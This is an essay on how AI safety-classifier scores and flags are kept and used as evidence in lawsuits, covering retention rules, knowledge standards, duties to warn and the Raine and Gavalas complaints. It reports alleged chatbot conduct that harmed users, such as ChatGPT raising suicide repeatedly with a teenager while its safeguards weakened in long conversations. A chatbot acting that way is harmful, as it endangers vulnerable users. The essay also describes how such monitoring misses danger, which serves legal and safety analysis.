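# Safety classifier records as legal evidence, and how they change the incentives to monitor AI

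## What do safety classifiers record, and how long are the records kept?

A safety classifier is a model that scores a message, a conversation or an account for a category of harm, such as self-harm or violence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft run such classifiers on their AI systems' traffic and store some of the results. Suppose a chatbot user describes a grudge against a neighbour. A classifier gives the message a high score for violence, and the company stores the score with the time and the account. Five weeks later the user attacks the neighbour, the neighbour sues the company, and the neighbour's lawyer asks for every score on the account. Engineers built the classifier to sort a huge volume of messages into a short queue, but in the lawsuit its scores become evidence of what the company knew and when.

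A developer that expects an opponent in court to demand its classifier records has reasons to store less, to set its alarms differently or, at the extreme, to stop monitoring altogether. The strength of those reasons depends partly on what the records contain and how long they are kept. Few records are strictly permanent, but for a court's purposes a record is permanent enough if it still exists on the day an opponent demands it.

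### From message to referral

The first record is the classifier's score. Companies publish little about the classifiers inside their own chatbots, but OpenAI offers outside developers a free one, and its output gives a fair idea of the format. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), the model takes text or images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, a flag and a score for each category, and, where relevant, the type of input that triggered it. In its developer guide, *Moderation*, OpenAI suggests using the categories and scores for logs and audit trails and to route items to human reviewers. To be useful later, a log entry also needs the time, an identifier for the account or request, and the classifier version, because an upgrade can change what the scores mean. At this stage, normally only the staff who run the system can see the entry.

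A score becomes a flag when it passes a threshold. The threshold need not be 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the result for an image that the company's model had flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35. Human review and reporting to the police have their own thresholds, so a stored flag shows only that the score passed the threshold for flagging. A log can also hold flags on the chatbot's replies, and OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal can trigger one.

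The system may then respond automatically. ChatGPT offers local crisis resources to users in distress, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Microsoft sells AI models to businesses through its Azure cloud service, where a filter checks prompts and replies in real time against configured thresholds. The transcript, if anyone keeps one, includes what the user saw, and the user can often keep a copy too.

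People then review some of the flagged items. At OpenAI, trained staff read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss it as low risk, find a breach of policy, or pass it up for closer review. Their decision, even a dismissal, becomes a new record, along with any note of the reasons. Anthropic says that, for its most capable models, none of its personnel can read retained conversations by default and only a small set of approved reviewers can open flagged ones. Reviewers at Microsoft retrieve items by request number and need a manager's approval, which presumably creates a record of who looked and when.

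After review, the company may warn the user, restrict their access or ban them. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* policy, it may also send the user the details and reasons. The user can appeal, which produces a second decision on the same facts. From this point on, copies of the record exist outside the company.

Referral is the last step and is rare. OpenAI staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm in more detail, assessing the risk against structured criteria. When conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk" to other people, the company notifies the police, who then hold a record that OpenAI cannot delete. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may also receive an alert about acute distress, but it does not give them access to the conversation. Besides these records of what users write, developers store monitor verdicts on what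 the AI itself did.

### What a score of 0.9 means

A score from OpenAI's moderation API expresses the model's confidence that the input breaks a policy, according to older OpenAI documentation that a user copied into *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a thread on the DeepLearning.AI forum. The documentation adds that scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", so a score of 0.9 does not mean there is a 90% chance that the user will hurt someone.

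Part of the problem is that the classifier measures whether text matches a category, so a novelist's murder scene may match the violence category perfectly even though nobody is in danger. The rest of the problem is statistical and depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are in all the traffic examined.

In an invented example, a company runs a classifier over a million conversations, of which one in 10,000, or 100 in all, is a real case. The classifier flags 90 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless conversations, which adds 9,999 false positives. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags are real cases, so the classifier's precision, the share of flagged items that are real, is about 0.9%. Suppose the company then runs the same classifier over 1,000 conversations that other people have already reported, and one in ten of these is real. The classifier flags 90 of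 the 100 real cases and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900, so its precision is about 91%.

The same reasoning applies to the score itself. Suppose that engineers trained the classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and that 90% of the training messages that scored 0.9 were harmful. In that set the odds of harm start at 1 to 1, and a score of 0.9 raises them to 9 to 1:

odds after the score = odds before the score × 9

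If one in 10,000 messages in live traffic is harmful, the odds that a given message is harmful start at 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by nine gives 9 to 9,999, or roughly one chance in 1,100. This assumes that harmful and harmless messages look the same in training as they do in use, which is doubtful. Engineers can calibrate a classifier by adjusting its scores until they match the frequencies observed in real traffic, but a lawyer who finds "0.9" in a log cannot tell from the number whether they did.

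A flag is still a good reason to examine a conversation. In the first example, a flagged conversation is about 89 times as likely to be a real case as one picked at random, so a company choosing which 10,000 conversations to examine out of a million should take flags into account. But a flag alone is quite weak evidence of what a human reviewer would have found.

### How long the records last

Anthropic publishes the most specific figures. When its systems flag a conversation as a policy violation, it keeps the messages for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. The same limits apply to individuals (*How long do you store my data?*) and businesses (*How long do you store my organization's data?*).

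OpenAI sets out its record-keeping rules for ChatGPT in *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and, for users who break its usage rules, in its *Europe privacy policy* and *US privacy policy*. It has a separate data guide for its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. Google has the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* for consumers and an abuse-monitoring policy for cloud customers. In the table, "no figure" means the company gives no separate period for scores.

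| Service | Ordinary conversation | Flagged or reviewed conversation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer | until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | up to 2 years | up to 7 years if flagged |
| Claude API | up to 30 days | up to 2 years | up to 7 years if flagged |
| ChatGPT, consumer | until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | no stated limit after a ban | no figure |
| OpenAI API | up to 30 days in abuse logs | longer if necessary to protect the service or third parties | up to 30 days, with the same exception |
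| Gemini, consumer | 18 months by default | up to 3 years after human review | no figure |
| Gemini on Google Cloud, most models | no abuse log | up to 90 days | no figure |

Private modes shorten these periods but don't eliminate the record. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes. Google keeps temporary Gemini chats for 72 hours, and its human reviewers may still see some of them to protect users and the public.

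Microsoft's automated reviewers do not store the prompts they check, but a sample of suspicious material can go into a separate store for human review. The company's data-privacy article for Azure gives no retention period for that store.

In workplace products, the customer controls how long much of the conversation text is kept, while the AI company decides how long to keep its own safety records. According to OpenAI, the owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can set any retention period of 90 days or more. Google lets Workspace administrators keep Gemini app conversations for up to 36 months.

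Anthropic's rules provide the clearest example of a score being kept longer than the conversation it rates. From the third year to the seventh, the company may hold a score and a category label for a message it no longer has. The gap was wider under an older statement, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*. Under that statement, the company kept scores for seven years on all products, whether or not the conversation was flagged, but kept the text of flagged business prompts for only 90 days.

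An orphaned score is hard to interpret unless the user kept a copy of the message. Without the text, the plaintiff cannot show that the message was a threat, the company cannot show that it was a film script, and nobody can run a newer classifier on it to check the result. An expert could still say something useful by using the precision of that version of the classifier at that threshold in that month, but those figures are in the engineers' test results, and the retention rules above cover user data. With only a score of 0.9 and no message to correct the misreading, a reader could easily make the mistake shown by the arithmetic.

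Google's consumer rule can produce the opposite problem, in which the text remains but the link to a person is missing. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, but it disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers.

### What survives zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer does not store a business customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. This arrangement has never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Some records are still kept for businesses that have it.

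OpenAI says its abuse logs hold customer content, such as prompts and responses, and metadata derived from that content, such as classifier outputs. Zero data retention excludes the customer content, but OpenAI does not list classifier outputs among the exclusions, so on a plain reading a score may stay in the log even though the text was never logged. Under every arrangement, including zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and read whatever its classifiers flag.

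A newer design splits the record between OpenAI and its customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announces Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across many related requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. A lawyer who wanted both the warning and the text behind it would have to ask both companies.

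Other providers have different rules on what they keep. Google logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days for one restricted version of its Gemini 4 Argon model. For customers with a negotiated master agreement, Google says these logs still meet zero-data-retention standards because they stay in the customer's own environment and no Google employee reviews them. Customers who ground Gemini's answers in Google Search cannot turn off a separate 30-day store, according to Google's *Vertex AI and zero data retention*. Microsoft will turn off storage and human review for approved customers, but it may keep running automated checks and may restrict a customer based on the results. Anthropic lists zero data retention agreements as an exception to its 30-day deletion rule but does not say there whether it keeps classifier scores under them, and it requires 30 days' storage for some of its most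 capable models.

### Discovery and the preservation duty

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. In US federal courts, a party can request anything relevant to a claim or defence, as long as it isn't privileged and the burden of producing it is proportionate to the case. This rule covers classifier scores and reviewers' notes, as it does other business records.

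The preservation duty requires a company to stop deleting relevant records once it expects a lawsuit, even if the ordinary retention period has ended. A judge can penalise a company that fails to keep them. Anthropic's policies allow it to keep chats for longer to resolve disputes, and OpenAI's allow it to hold data for as long as a subpoena requires. A court has at least once ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted.

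The duty covers only records that still exist when it begins. In California and Texas, an injured person ordinarily has two years to sue. Suppose the neighbour in the opening example files on the last permitted day, and the chatbot runs under Anthropic's retention rules. The flagged message may have been deleted five weeks earlier, unless the company anticipated the lawsuit and stopped the deletion. The company could still keep the classifier score for almost five more years.

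## When does a stored flag count as knowledge in law?

If the neighbour's lawyer obtains the violence score, it proves that the company's software rated the message as violent. The lawyer may need more evidence to prove that the company knew of a threat. Some laws the neighbour could sue under require that the company was aware of the particular threat, while others require only that a careful company would have found out about it.

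### Three standards of knowledge

Actual knowledge is awareness of a specific fact. If a reviewer reads the user's message and understands it as a threat against the neighbour, the reviewer has actual knowledge, and courts will normally attribute that knowledge to the reviewer's employer. An executive who knows only that a few of the company's millions of users must be planning violence is aware of a general risk, which is not actual knowledge.

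Constructive knowledge is knowledge that the law attributes to someone who should have known. A court compares the company with a reasonable company in the same position. If a reasonable company would have read the flagged message, the court treats this one as knowing the message's contents, even if it left the message unread in the queue.

Wilful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact one believes is probably true. The US Supreme Court defined it in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011). SEB had a US patent on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Another company, Pentalpha, bought one in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying, and started selling its fryer after he found nothing.

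According to the Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a wilfully blind defendant must personally believe that a fact is very likely to be true and must deliberately do something to avoid finding out. The Court held that a jury could find that Pentalpha met both conditions. Wilful blindness requires more than recklessness, which is merely knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk, or negligence, which is not knowing of such a risk when one should have.

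A policy of never opening flags would probably count as deliberate action. The condition about belief is harder to meet. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a flagged one had only a 0.9% chance of being real, which is nowhere near a high probability. But the chance rises quickly when flags accumulate on one account. Each flag from that classifier multiplies the odds by 90 (its 90% detection rate divided by its 1% false-alarm rate), so if one account in 10,000 is dangerous, the odds that a flagged account is dangerous are:

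- after one flag, 90 to 9,999, or about 0.9%
- after two flags, 8,100 to 9,999, or about 45%
- after three flags, 729,000 to 9,999, or about 99%.

This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. For example, a crime novelist may set off the same false alarm every day. Still, if a company had measured high precision for accounts with several flags and then told its staff not to open those accounts, it would come close to the Supreme Court's definition.

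### Does a company know about a score that nobody has read?

Wilful blindness covers a company that avoids looking at its classifier's scores. More often, a score sits unread in a log because the review queue was long or the score fell just short of the threshold for human review.

The best argument for treating a stored flag as the company's knowledge is that a company has no mind, so a court always has to construct its knowledge from its staff, systems and files. The company built the classifier to find dangerous messages, chose the threshold, and may let the software restrict an account without asking anyone. If it trusts the score enough to lock a user out, it can hardly tell a court that the score gave it no information. And if stored flags didn't count, a company could avoid legal knowledge by replacing its human readers with software.

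*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) offers a theory that would help a plaintiff make this argument. It proposes that courts treat an AI system's predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. The aim is to use the system's behaviour as evidence of the human choices that shaped it, without making the AI a legal person. Under this approach, a score of 0.9 for violence would be evidence that harm was foreseeable, and a design in which nothing happens after such a score would be evidence of how much care the designers took.

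The best counterargument is that knowledge requires someone who understands the fact. Courts attribute an employee's knowledge to the employer, but a classifier is not an employee, and current law treats AI as property, as Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge. The score also rates the text, not the danger, which is the fact that matters. A company with 10,089 flags, of which 90 are real, might know that roughly 90 of those conversations are dangerous, but not which ones. It is still aware only of a general risk, although a much more concentrated one than the executive's.

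American judges have faced a similar question in criminal cases about child abuse images. Google's software matched users' files to images its staff had identified earlier, and Google reported the users without anyone there opening the new files. In United States v. Wilson (2021), a federal appeals court in California held that the police needed a warrant to open the files, partly because an officer who looked at them learned more than Google had known. A year earlier, in United States v. Miller, another appeals court reached the opposite result because the match made the contents virtually certain. Both rulings concern police searches, so they don't settle what a company knows when someone sues it, but they suggest that reliability matters. A match with a known image is far more reliable than a classifier's rating of a new sentence.

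If a law requires actual knowledge, the company probably has the stronger argument about whether an unread score counts as knowledge. That argument matters much less if the standard is what the company should have known, because the score can then help the plaintiff even if nobody at the company knew anything.

### Negligence and the duty to protect

To win a negligence case, the neighbour must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused the injury. A flag is relevant to breach because it helps to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the company had notice, meaning information that should have prompted it to act.

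If nobody read the flag, much depends on whether a reasonable company would have read it. If reading a flagged conversation takes five minutes, reading all 10,089 would take about 841 hours, or a little over nine hours for each of the 90 real cases. A jury might consider nine hours of work a small burden for a chance to prevent an attack. The company would reply that its reviewers would miss some of the 90 and would have to read 9,999 harmless private conversations.

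The neighbour must also show that reading the message would have changed the outcome. If a reviewer would reasonably have taken it for a joke, the failure to read it caused no harm. This is hard to prove either way if the company kept the score but deleted the message.

A plaintiff must first show that the company owed a duty. US common law ordinarily doesn't require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person's violence. Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California created one exception, and the law professor Anat Lior argues for extending it to AI companies in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026).

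Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told those treating him that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who detained him briefly, found him rational and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or should have concluded, that a patient is seriously dangerous to an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, another 17 permit therapists to disclose a threat, and four do neither.

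The duty also covers what a therapist should have concluded, so constructive knowledge is enough. Under a similar rule for AI companies, even an unread flag could matter. But the comparison is imperfect, because Poddar's therapist had listened to him and was professionally trained to assess what he said, whereas nobody at the company has assessed anything if a flag goes unread.

Lior starts from the reason for the Tarasoff duty, which is that someone with special knowledge of a serious danger, and some responsibility for the person who poses it, is in a position to act. AI companies may have such knowledge, since most already run systems that flag dangerous conversations. A general-purpose AI company also has less reason not to act, because it owes its users a much weaker duty of confidentiality than the strict one a therapist breaks by warning a victim. Lior regards OpenAI's handling of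 the account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker, who killed eight people in British Columbia in February 2026, as a relatively straightforward case because classifiers had flagged the content and people had reviewed it.

Lior also sets out the main objections. Even trained therapists are poor at predicting violence, and content moderators aren't clinicians. With hundreds of millions of users and plenty of violent talk online, mistaken reports could harm many innocent people. Users often name no target, so it may be unclear whom the company should warn. A broad duty could push companies into more surveillance and give governments access to what they find, or it could discourage companies from monitoring at all. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness as an excuse. But wilful blindness probably doesn't cover a company that monitors little, because under the Global-Tech test ignorance is wilful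 only if the company already believes the fact is probably true.

Lior's *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?* suggests a narrower duty that would address some of these points. It would apply only when a system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it, with an initial focus on the most serious and credible threats. Companies would not be liable for thousands of unread false positives. But the neighbour could not rely on an unread flag, even if the score was 0.99 and the queue was long only because the company employed too few reviewers. Extending the duty to flags that a reasonable company would have reviewed would close that gap, though courts would then have to decide how many reviewers are enough.

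The neighbour may not need Tarasoff if the chatbot helped to plan the attack. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, imposes a duty of reasonable care on anyone whose own conduct creates a risk of physical harm, as Mukherjee and Chang note. A plaintiff can then argue that the company's product made the danger worse, not just that the company knew of a threat. A flag on the chatbot's reply may help the plaintiff more than a flag on the user's message.

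When the harm is to the user, the developer might also have a fiduciary duty. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a developer that designs an assistant to invite long-term reliance owes its users the duties of a fiduciary, someone who must act in another person's interests. Whoever controls the monitoring and the thresholds for intervention would owe users care and good faith in setting them. The argument is mainly ethical, although it draws on fiduciary law. The family of a user who died could build on it, but it would do little to help the neighbour, to whom the company never made any commitment. A duty of loyalty to the user could even be a reason not to tell the police.

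### Product liability and punitive damages

The neighbour could also claim that the chatbot is a defective product, but it's uncertain whether this would work. Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that American courts have usually treated software as a service and that strict product liability may not extend to language models.

If product liability law applies, flags have a different use. Strict liability for a defective design doesn't, in principle, depend on what the manufacturer knew. A failure-to-warn claim usually does, but the relevant knowledge is of the hazard, not of the individual victim. In California, for example, a manufacturer must warn of risks that it knew about or that the scientific knowledge of the time made knowable. General knowledge may therefore be all that the plaintiff needs, even though it is too vague to count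 as actual knowledge of a threat.

In a product liability case, a monthly chart of classifier scores can be strong evidence, even though a single unread score is weak. Suppose a company's dashboard shows self-harm flags rising from 2,000 a month to 6,000 after a model update. The chart would suggest a problem with the new version even if nobody had read the conversations. The company could answer that it had changed the classifier's threshold or gained users, but it would need its engineers' records to prove it.

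The same records matter for punitive damages, which a court awards to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. In California the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so negligence isn't enough. Malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have been responsible for the conduct or approved it. A score that no human saw can hardly prove conscious disregard by a senior manager, and even a junior reviewer's note doesn't prove it directly. An email exchange in which an executive receives the chart and decides to leave the model unchanged would come much closer.

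### Reporting duties and lost protections

Under some statutes, knowledge itself triggers an obligation. The clearest American example is 18 U.S.C. 2258A, *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), which covers child sexual abuse material. It requires an online provider to report apparent offences as soon as reasonably possible after "obtaining actual knowledge of any facts or circumstances" that indicate them. The provider sends the report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit that passes reports to the police.

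The same statute does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material. The penalties apply only to a provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*, the maximum fine for a first offence is now $850,000 for a service with at least 100 million monthly users and $600,000 for a smaller one. For repeat offences, the limits are $1 million and $850,000. A company can therefore comply fully without ever scanning, but if it does scan, it must report each apparent offence it learns of.

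Two young men sued Twitter, now X, over sexual images of them, taken when they were minors, that other users had posted. Twitter had told one of them that it had reviewed the content and found no violation of its policies. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (2025), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that Twitter had failed to report the images promptly. In a passage of Judge Forrest's opinion quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face Child Sex Abuse Reporting Claims, 9th Circuit Rules*, the court treated Twitter's statement that it had "reviewed the content" as the evidence of actual knowledge. Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from many lawsuits over users' posts, didn't block the claim because the claim didn't require Twitter to search its platform.

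The plaintiffs still have to prove their case. The ruling matters for AI companies because the reviewer's conclusion didn't protect Twitter at this stage. Once a person has looked at the material, the company can no longer argue that nobody saw it, though it can still argue that the reviewer misjudged it. The court did not need to decide whether a classifier's output would be enough to establish actual knowledge. That question is less pressing for OpenAI, which keeps suspected images for manual review, because a reviewer who recognises the material has actual knowledge on any reading of the statute.

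In the European Union, a company can lose its protection from liability because of what it knows. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, a company that stores information supplied by its users isn't liable for illegal content if it has no actual knowledge of it, or if it acts quickly to remove or block the content once it knows. To resist a claim for damages, the company must also be unaware of facts or circumstances that make the illegality apparent. Such awareness is a lower standard than actual knowledge, and a clear enough flag might meet it.

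Under Article 7, a company doesn't lose this protection merely because it investigates its own service diligently and in good faith. But according to the Act's preamble, those investigations can give it actual knowledge, although a general awareness that people misuse the service isn't enough. Once a reviewer finds that a stored file is illegal, the company must therefore act promptly on that file to keep the protection. It is less clear whether an unread flag has the same effect, because that depends on whether a score can make illegality "apparent".

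Lawyers also disagree about whether these articles cover chatbots at all. The protection applies to information a user provides and asks the company to store. A user's prompts and uploaded files fit that description fairly well, as do conversations the user publishes through a sharing link. The chatbot's replies fit it badly, because the company's own model wrote them. The argument that the user provided the replies by asking for them and choosing their subject seems weak.

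If the articles don't cover a chatbot's replies, Article 7 doesn't protect a company whose log shows that it flagged its own chatbot's dangerous advice, and what the flag proves depends on national liability law. It is also unclear whether the replies fall under Article 18, which requires hosting companies to inform the authorities when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

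### Copyright after Cox v. Sony

For a few months, a copyright case was the best American authority for treating an AI company's safety systems as a source of knowledge. Concord Music Group and other publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics, partly on the theory that Anthropic was contributing to infringement by Claude's users. The judge dismissed that claim in March 2025, in part because the publishers hadn't shown that Anthropic knew of any infringement by users (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Nixes Most of Music Publishers' AI Copyright Suit*, 2025).

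The publishers tried again, relying on Claude's guardrails, the filters meant to stop it from reproducing lyrics. They alleged that Anthropic had built the guardrails after detecting specific infringements, had collected prompts and outputs containing their lyrics to improve them, and had studied how users got around them. They also alleged that Anthropic became aware of each specific prompt that triggered a guardrail. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the claim proceed in October 2025 (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*).

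That order states that, based on these allegations, "Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement". At this stage of a lawsuit, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and Anthropic insisted that these were "not true". The judge noted that the court could revisit the facts later. She didn't decide whether having "reason to know" would have been enough, because the allegations met the stricter standard. The order therefore shows that a plaintiff can plead actual knowledge by pointing to automatic guardrail records, but it leaves open whether the records existed in the form alleged and whether a record nobody read would count as knowledge at trial.

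On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court decided Cox v. Sony, a dispute over whether the internet provider Cox was liable for subscribers who shared music illegally. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices in two years. Cox had terminated only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, although it had cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

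The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had found contributory infringement where a defendant knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). Seven justices now required intent, which can be proved only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that its service is tailored to infringement, with no other substantial use. Ochoa objects that the majority ignored the difference between selling a video recorder, after which the manufacturer has no further contact with the buyer, and running a service for a customer whose infringement the provider has discovered.

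On 20 April 2026 the publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious claims against Anthropic in Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). They gave no reason, but Complete Music Update's *Music publishers suing Anthropic have also dropped some of their claims* (2026) attributes the dismissal to Cox. The New York Times later also dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

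After Cox, a flag showing that a user extracted copyrighted lyrics cannot by itself make an AI company liable for contributory infringement, even if employees read it. Records of how the company responded may help its defence, since the Court counted Cox's warnings, suspensions and terminations as evidence that it hadn't encouraged infringement. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) identifies product design, marketing and internal messages as the evidence that will matter for AI companies. An internal message proposing to weaken a guardrail because users like getting full lyrics would damage the company's defence much more than the flags would.

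The two other justices would have kept a wider form of liability, for aiding and abetting. They agreed that Cox should win, partly because it knew which internet connection had been used but not who was infringing. An AI company's log is often more specific, with an account and the exact exchange, so a flag might have mattered more under their approach. But the majority's rule is the law, and it applies only to copyright, so it gives an AI company no direct defence to the neighbour's negligence claim.

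### What a flag proves under each rule

In the table, a reviewed flag is one that a person read and judged to be a real case.

| Legal rule | Mental state required | What an unread flag proves | What a reviewed flag proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if the company owed a duty | None beyond what a reasonable company would have known | That the company had information it could have read, which supports foreseeability | That the company had notice of the danger |
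| Tarasoff duty, if courts extend it to AI | The company determined, or should have determined, that the user was dangerous | Possibly that it should have known; nothing under Lior's narrower version | That the duty applies, if the danger was serious and the victim identifiable |
| Product liability for failure to warn | The hazard was known or knowable | Little alone; a rising total can show a known hazard | How the hazard arises, and that staff understood it |
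| Punitive damages in California | Conscious disregard of safety, with a senior manager responsible | Almost nothing, unless managers chose to ignore flags they trusted | Little, unless managers learned of it and did nothing |
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Actual knowledge | Probably not enough to require a report | That the company must report |
| Digital Services Act, Article 6, where it applies | Actual knowledge or, for damages, awareness of facts that make illegality apparent | Unsettled | That the company must act quickly to keep its protection |
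| Contributory copyright infringement | Intent, shown by encouragement or a service tailored to infringement | Nothing sufficient | Knowledge, which is not enough by itself |

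## How have stored flags been used in lawsuits against AI developers?

Injured people and bereaved families have made classifier records central to several lawsuits against OpenAI and Google. In some cases, nobody at the company seems to have read the flags, so the plaintiffs base their arguments on the number of flags and how high the scores were. In others, employees apparently read the flagged conversations and decided what to do, and the plaintiffs' arguments are about that decision. Most of the public evidence comes from complaints, which start a lawsuit by setting out allegations that the plaintiff doesn't have to prove until later.

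### Unread flags: Raine and Gavalas

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety and then his suicidal thoughts, and he died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation technology scored every message and image in Adam's conversations. It allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Weekly flags allegedly rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025.

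The lawyers use these numbers to argue that OpenAI had notice of the danger. To show that the flags were reliable, they cite an OpenAI figure that its moderation tool can detect self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. They argue from the rising weekly count that the danger was visible and growing. They also cite other data that OpenAI had stored. ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline", and usage data showed him spending 3.7 hours a day on it by March 2025.

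Finally, the parents argue that OpenAI could have acted. ChatGPT already refused requests for the full text of copyrighted books, but the parents allege that no system ever stopped one of Adam's conversations. They also allege that OpenAI could send flagged messages to human reviewers but chose not to for suicide and self-harm. If that is true, the flags went unread because of a policy rather than a backlog, which is worse for OpenAI. The policy might even support an argument of wilful blindness, if the parents could show that OpenAI believed Adam in particular was probably at risk. They may not need to show this, because their main claims are for negligence and product liability, and neither requires proof that a particular employee knew about Adam.

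The accuracy figure is the weakest part of the argument. If one message in 500 is about self-harm, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.8% of the time. But the low base rate across all users does little to help OpenAI with Adam's account. By the lawyers' count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, so the classifier was presumably right about the subject of most of the messages it flagged. That doesn't show it was right about the danger. The complaint calls the results "probability scores", but OpenAI's older documentation warned against reading them as probabilities. Just over half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50% or less.

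The parents also use the counts as evidence that the product was badly designed. In February 2025, they allege, OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off ChatGPT's list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. If his total use also grew about tenfold, the share of his messages about self-harm barely changed, so the increase is weaker evidence of an effect than it appears. The figures are consistent with either a design that drew him in or a condition that was getting worse for other reasons.

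These may not have been stored flags. The complaint presents the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but it attributes at least one of them to the Moderation API, which people outside OpenAI can also use. Adam's parents had found his conversations on his devices, so their lawyers could have run the messages through the same tool after his death. Scores obtained that way would support a claim of negligence or defective design by showing what OpenAI's technology could detect, but they wouldn't show that any flag was in OpenAI's logs in March 2025. OpenAI's records could settle the question in discovery, if it kept them.

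In the complaint, the lawyers also say that Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of a noose on the morning he died, and that the Moderation API rated it 0% for self-harm. The score weakens the claim that OpenAI's system detected the danger that morning, but it supports the claim that the product was defective, because anyone who had read the earlier messages would have understood the picture. The lawyers allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations, not just single messages, and that this analysis "would have revealed" textbook warning signs. The wording suggests that nobody had run this analysis on Adam's conversations, so the lawyers are alleging constructive knowledge, meaning what OpenAI would have known if it had looked.

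The complaint supports the flags with evidence of what OpenAI knew about its product in general. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The lawyers also cite test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The model handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time in single-prompt tests, but only 73.5% of the time in longer exchanges. This evidence is probably more useful for the failure-to-warn claim than the 377 flags, because it concerns the product rather than one user. However, OpenAI published both the blog post and the test results in August 2025, so the parents still have to prove that it knew of the problem before April.

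Gavalas v. Google involves a simpler version of the same argument. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide in October 2025 after weeks of intense conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot. His father sued, alleging that Google's systems put 38 "sensitive query" flags on his son's account in about five weeks and that nobody reviewed them.

"Sensitive query" is a much vaguer label than a self-harm score. It could cover a suicidal message, a violent one or an embarrassing medical question, so 38 such flags may be weaker evidence of what the system detected than Raine's 23 scores above 90%. The father's claim of notice therefore relies mostly on frequency. The system flagged the account slightly more than once a day, and a reasonable company would arguably have opened the account at least once.

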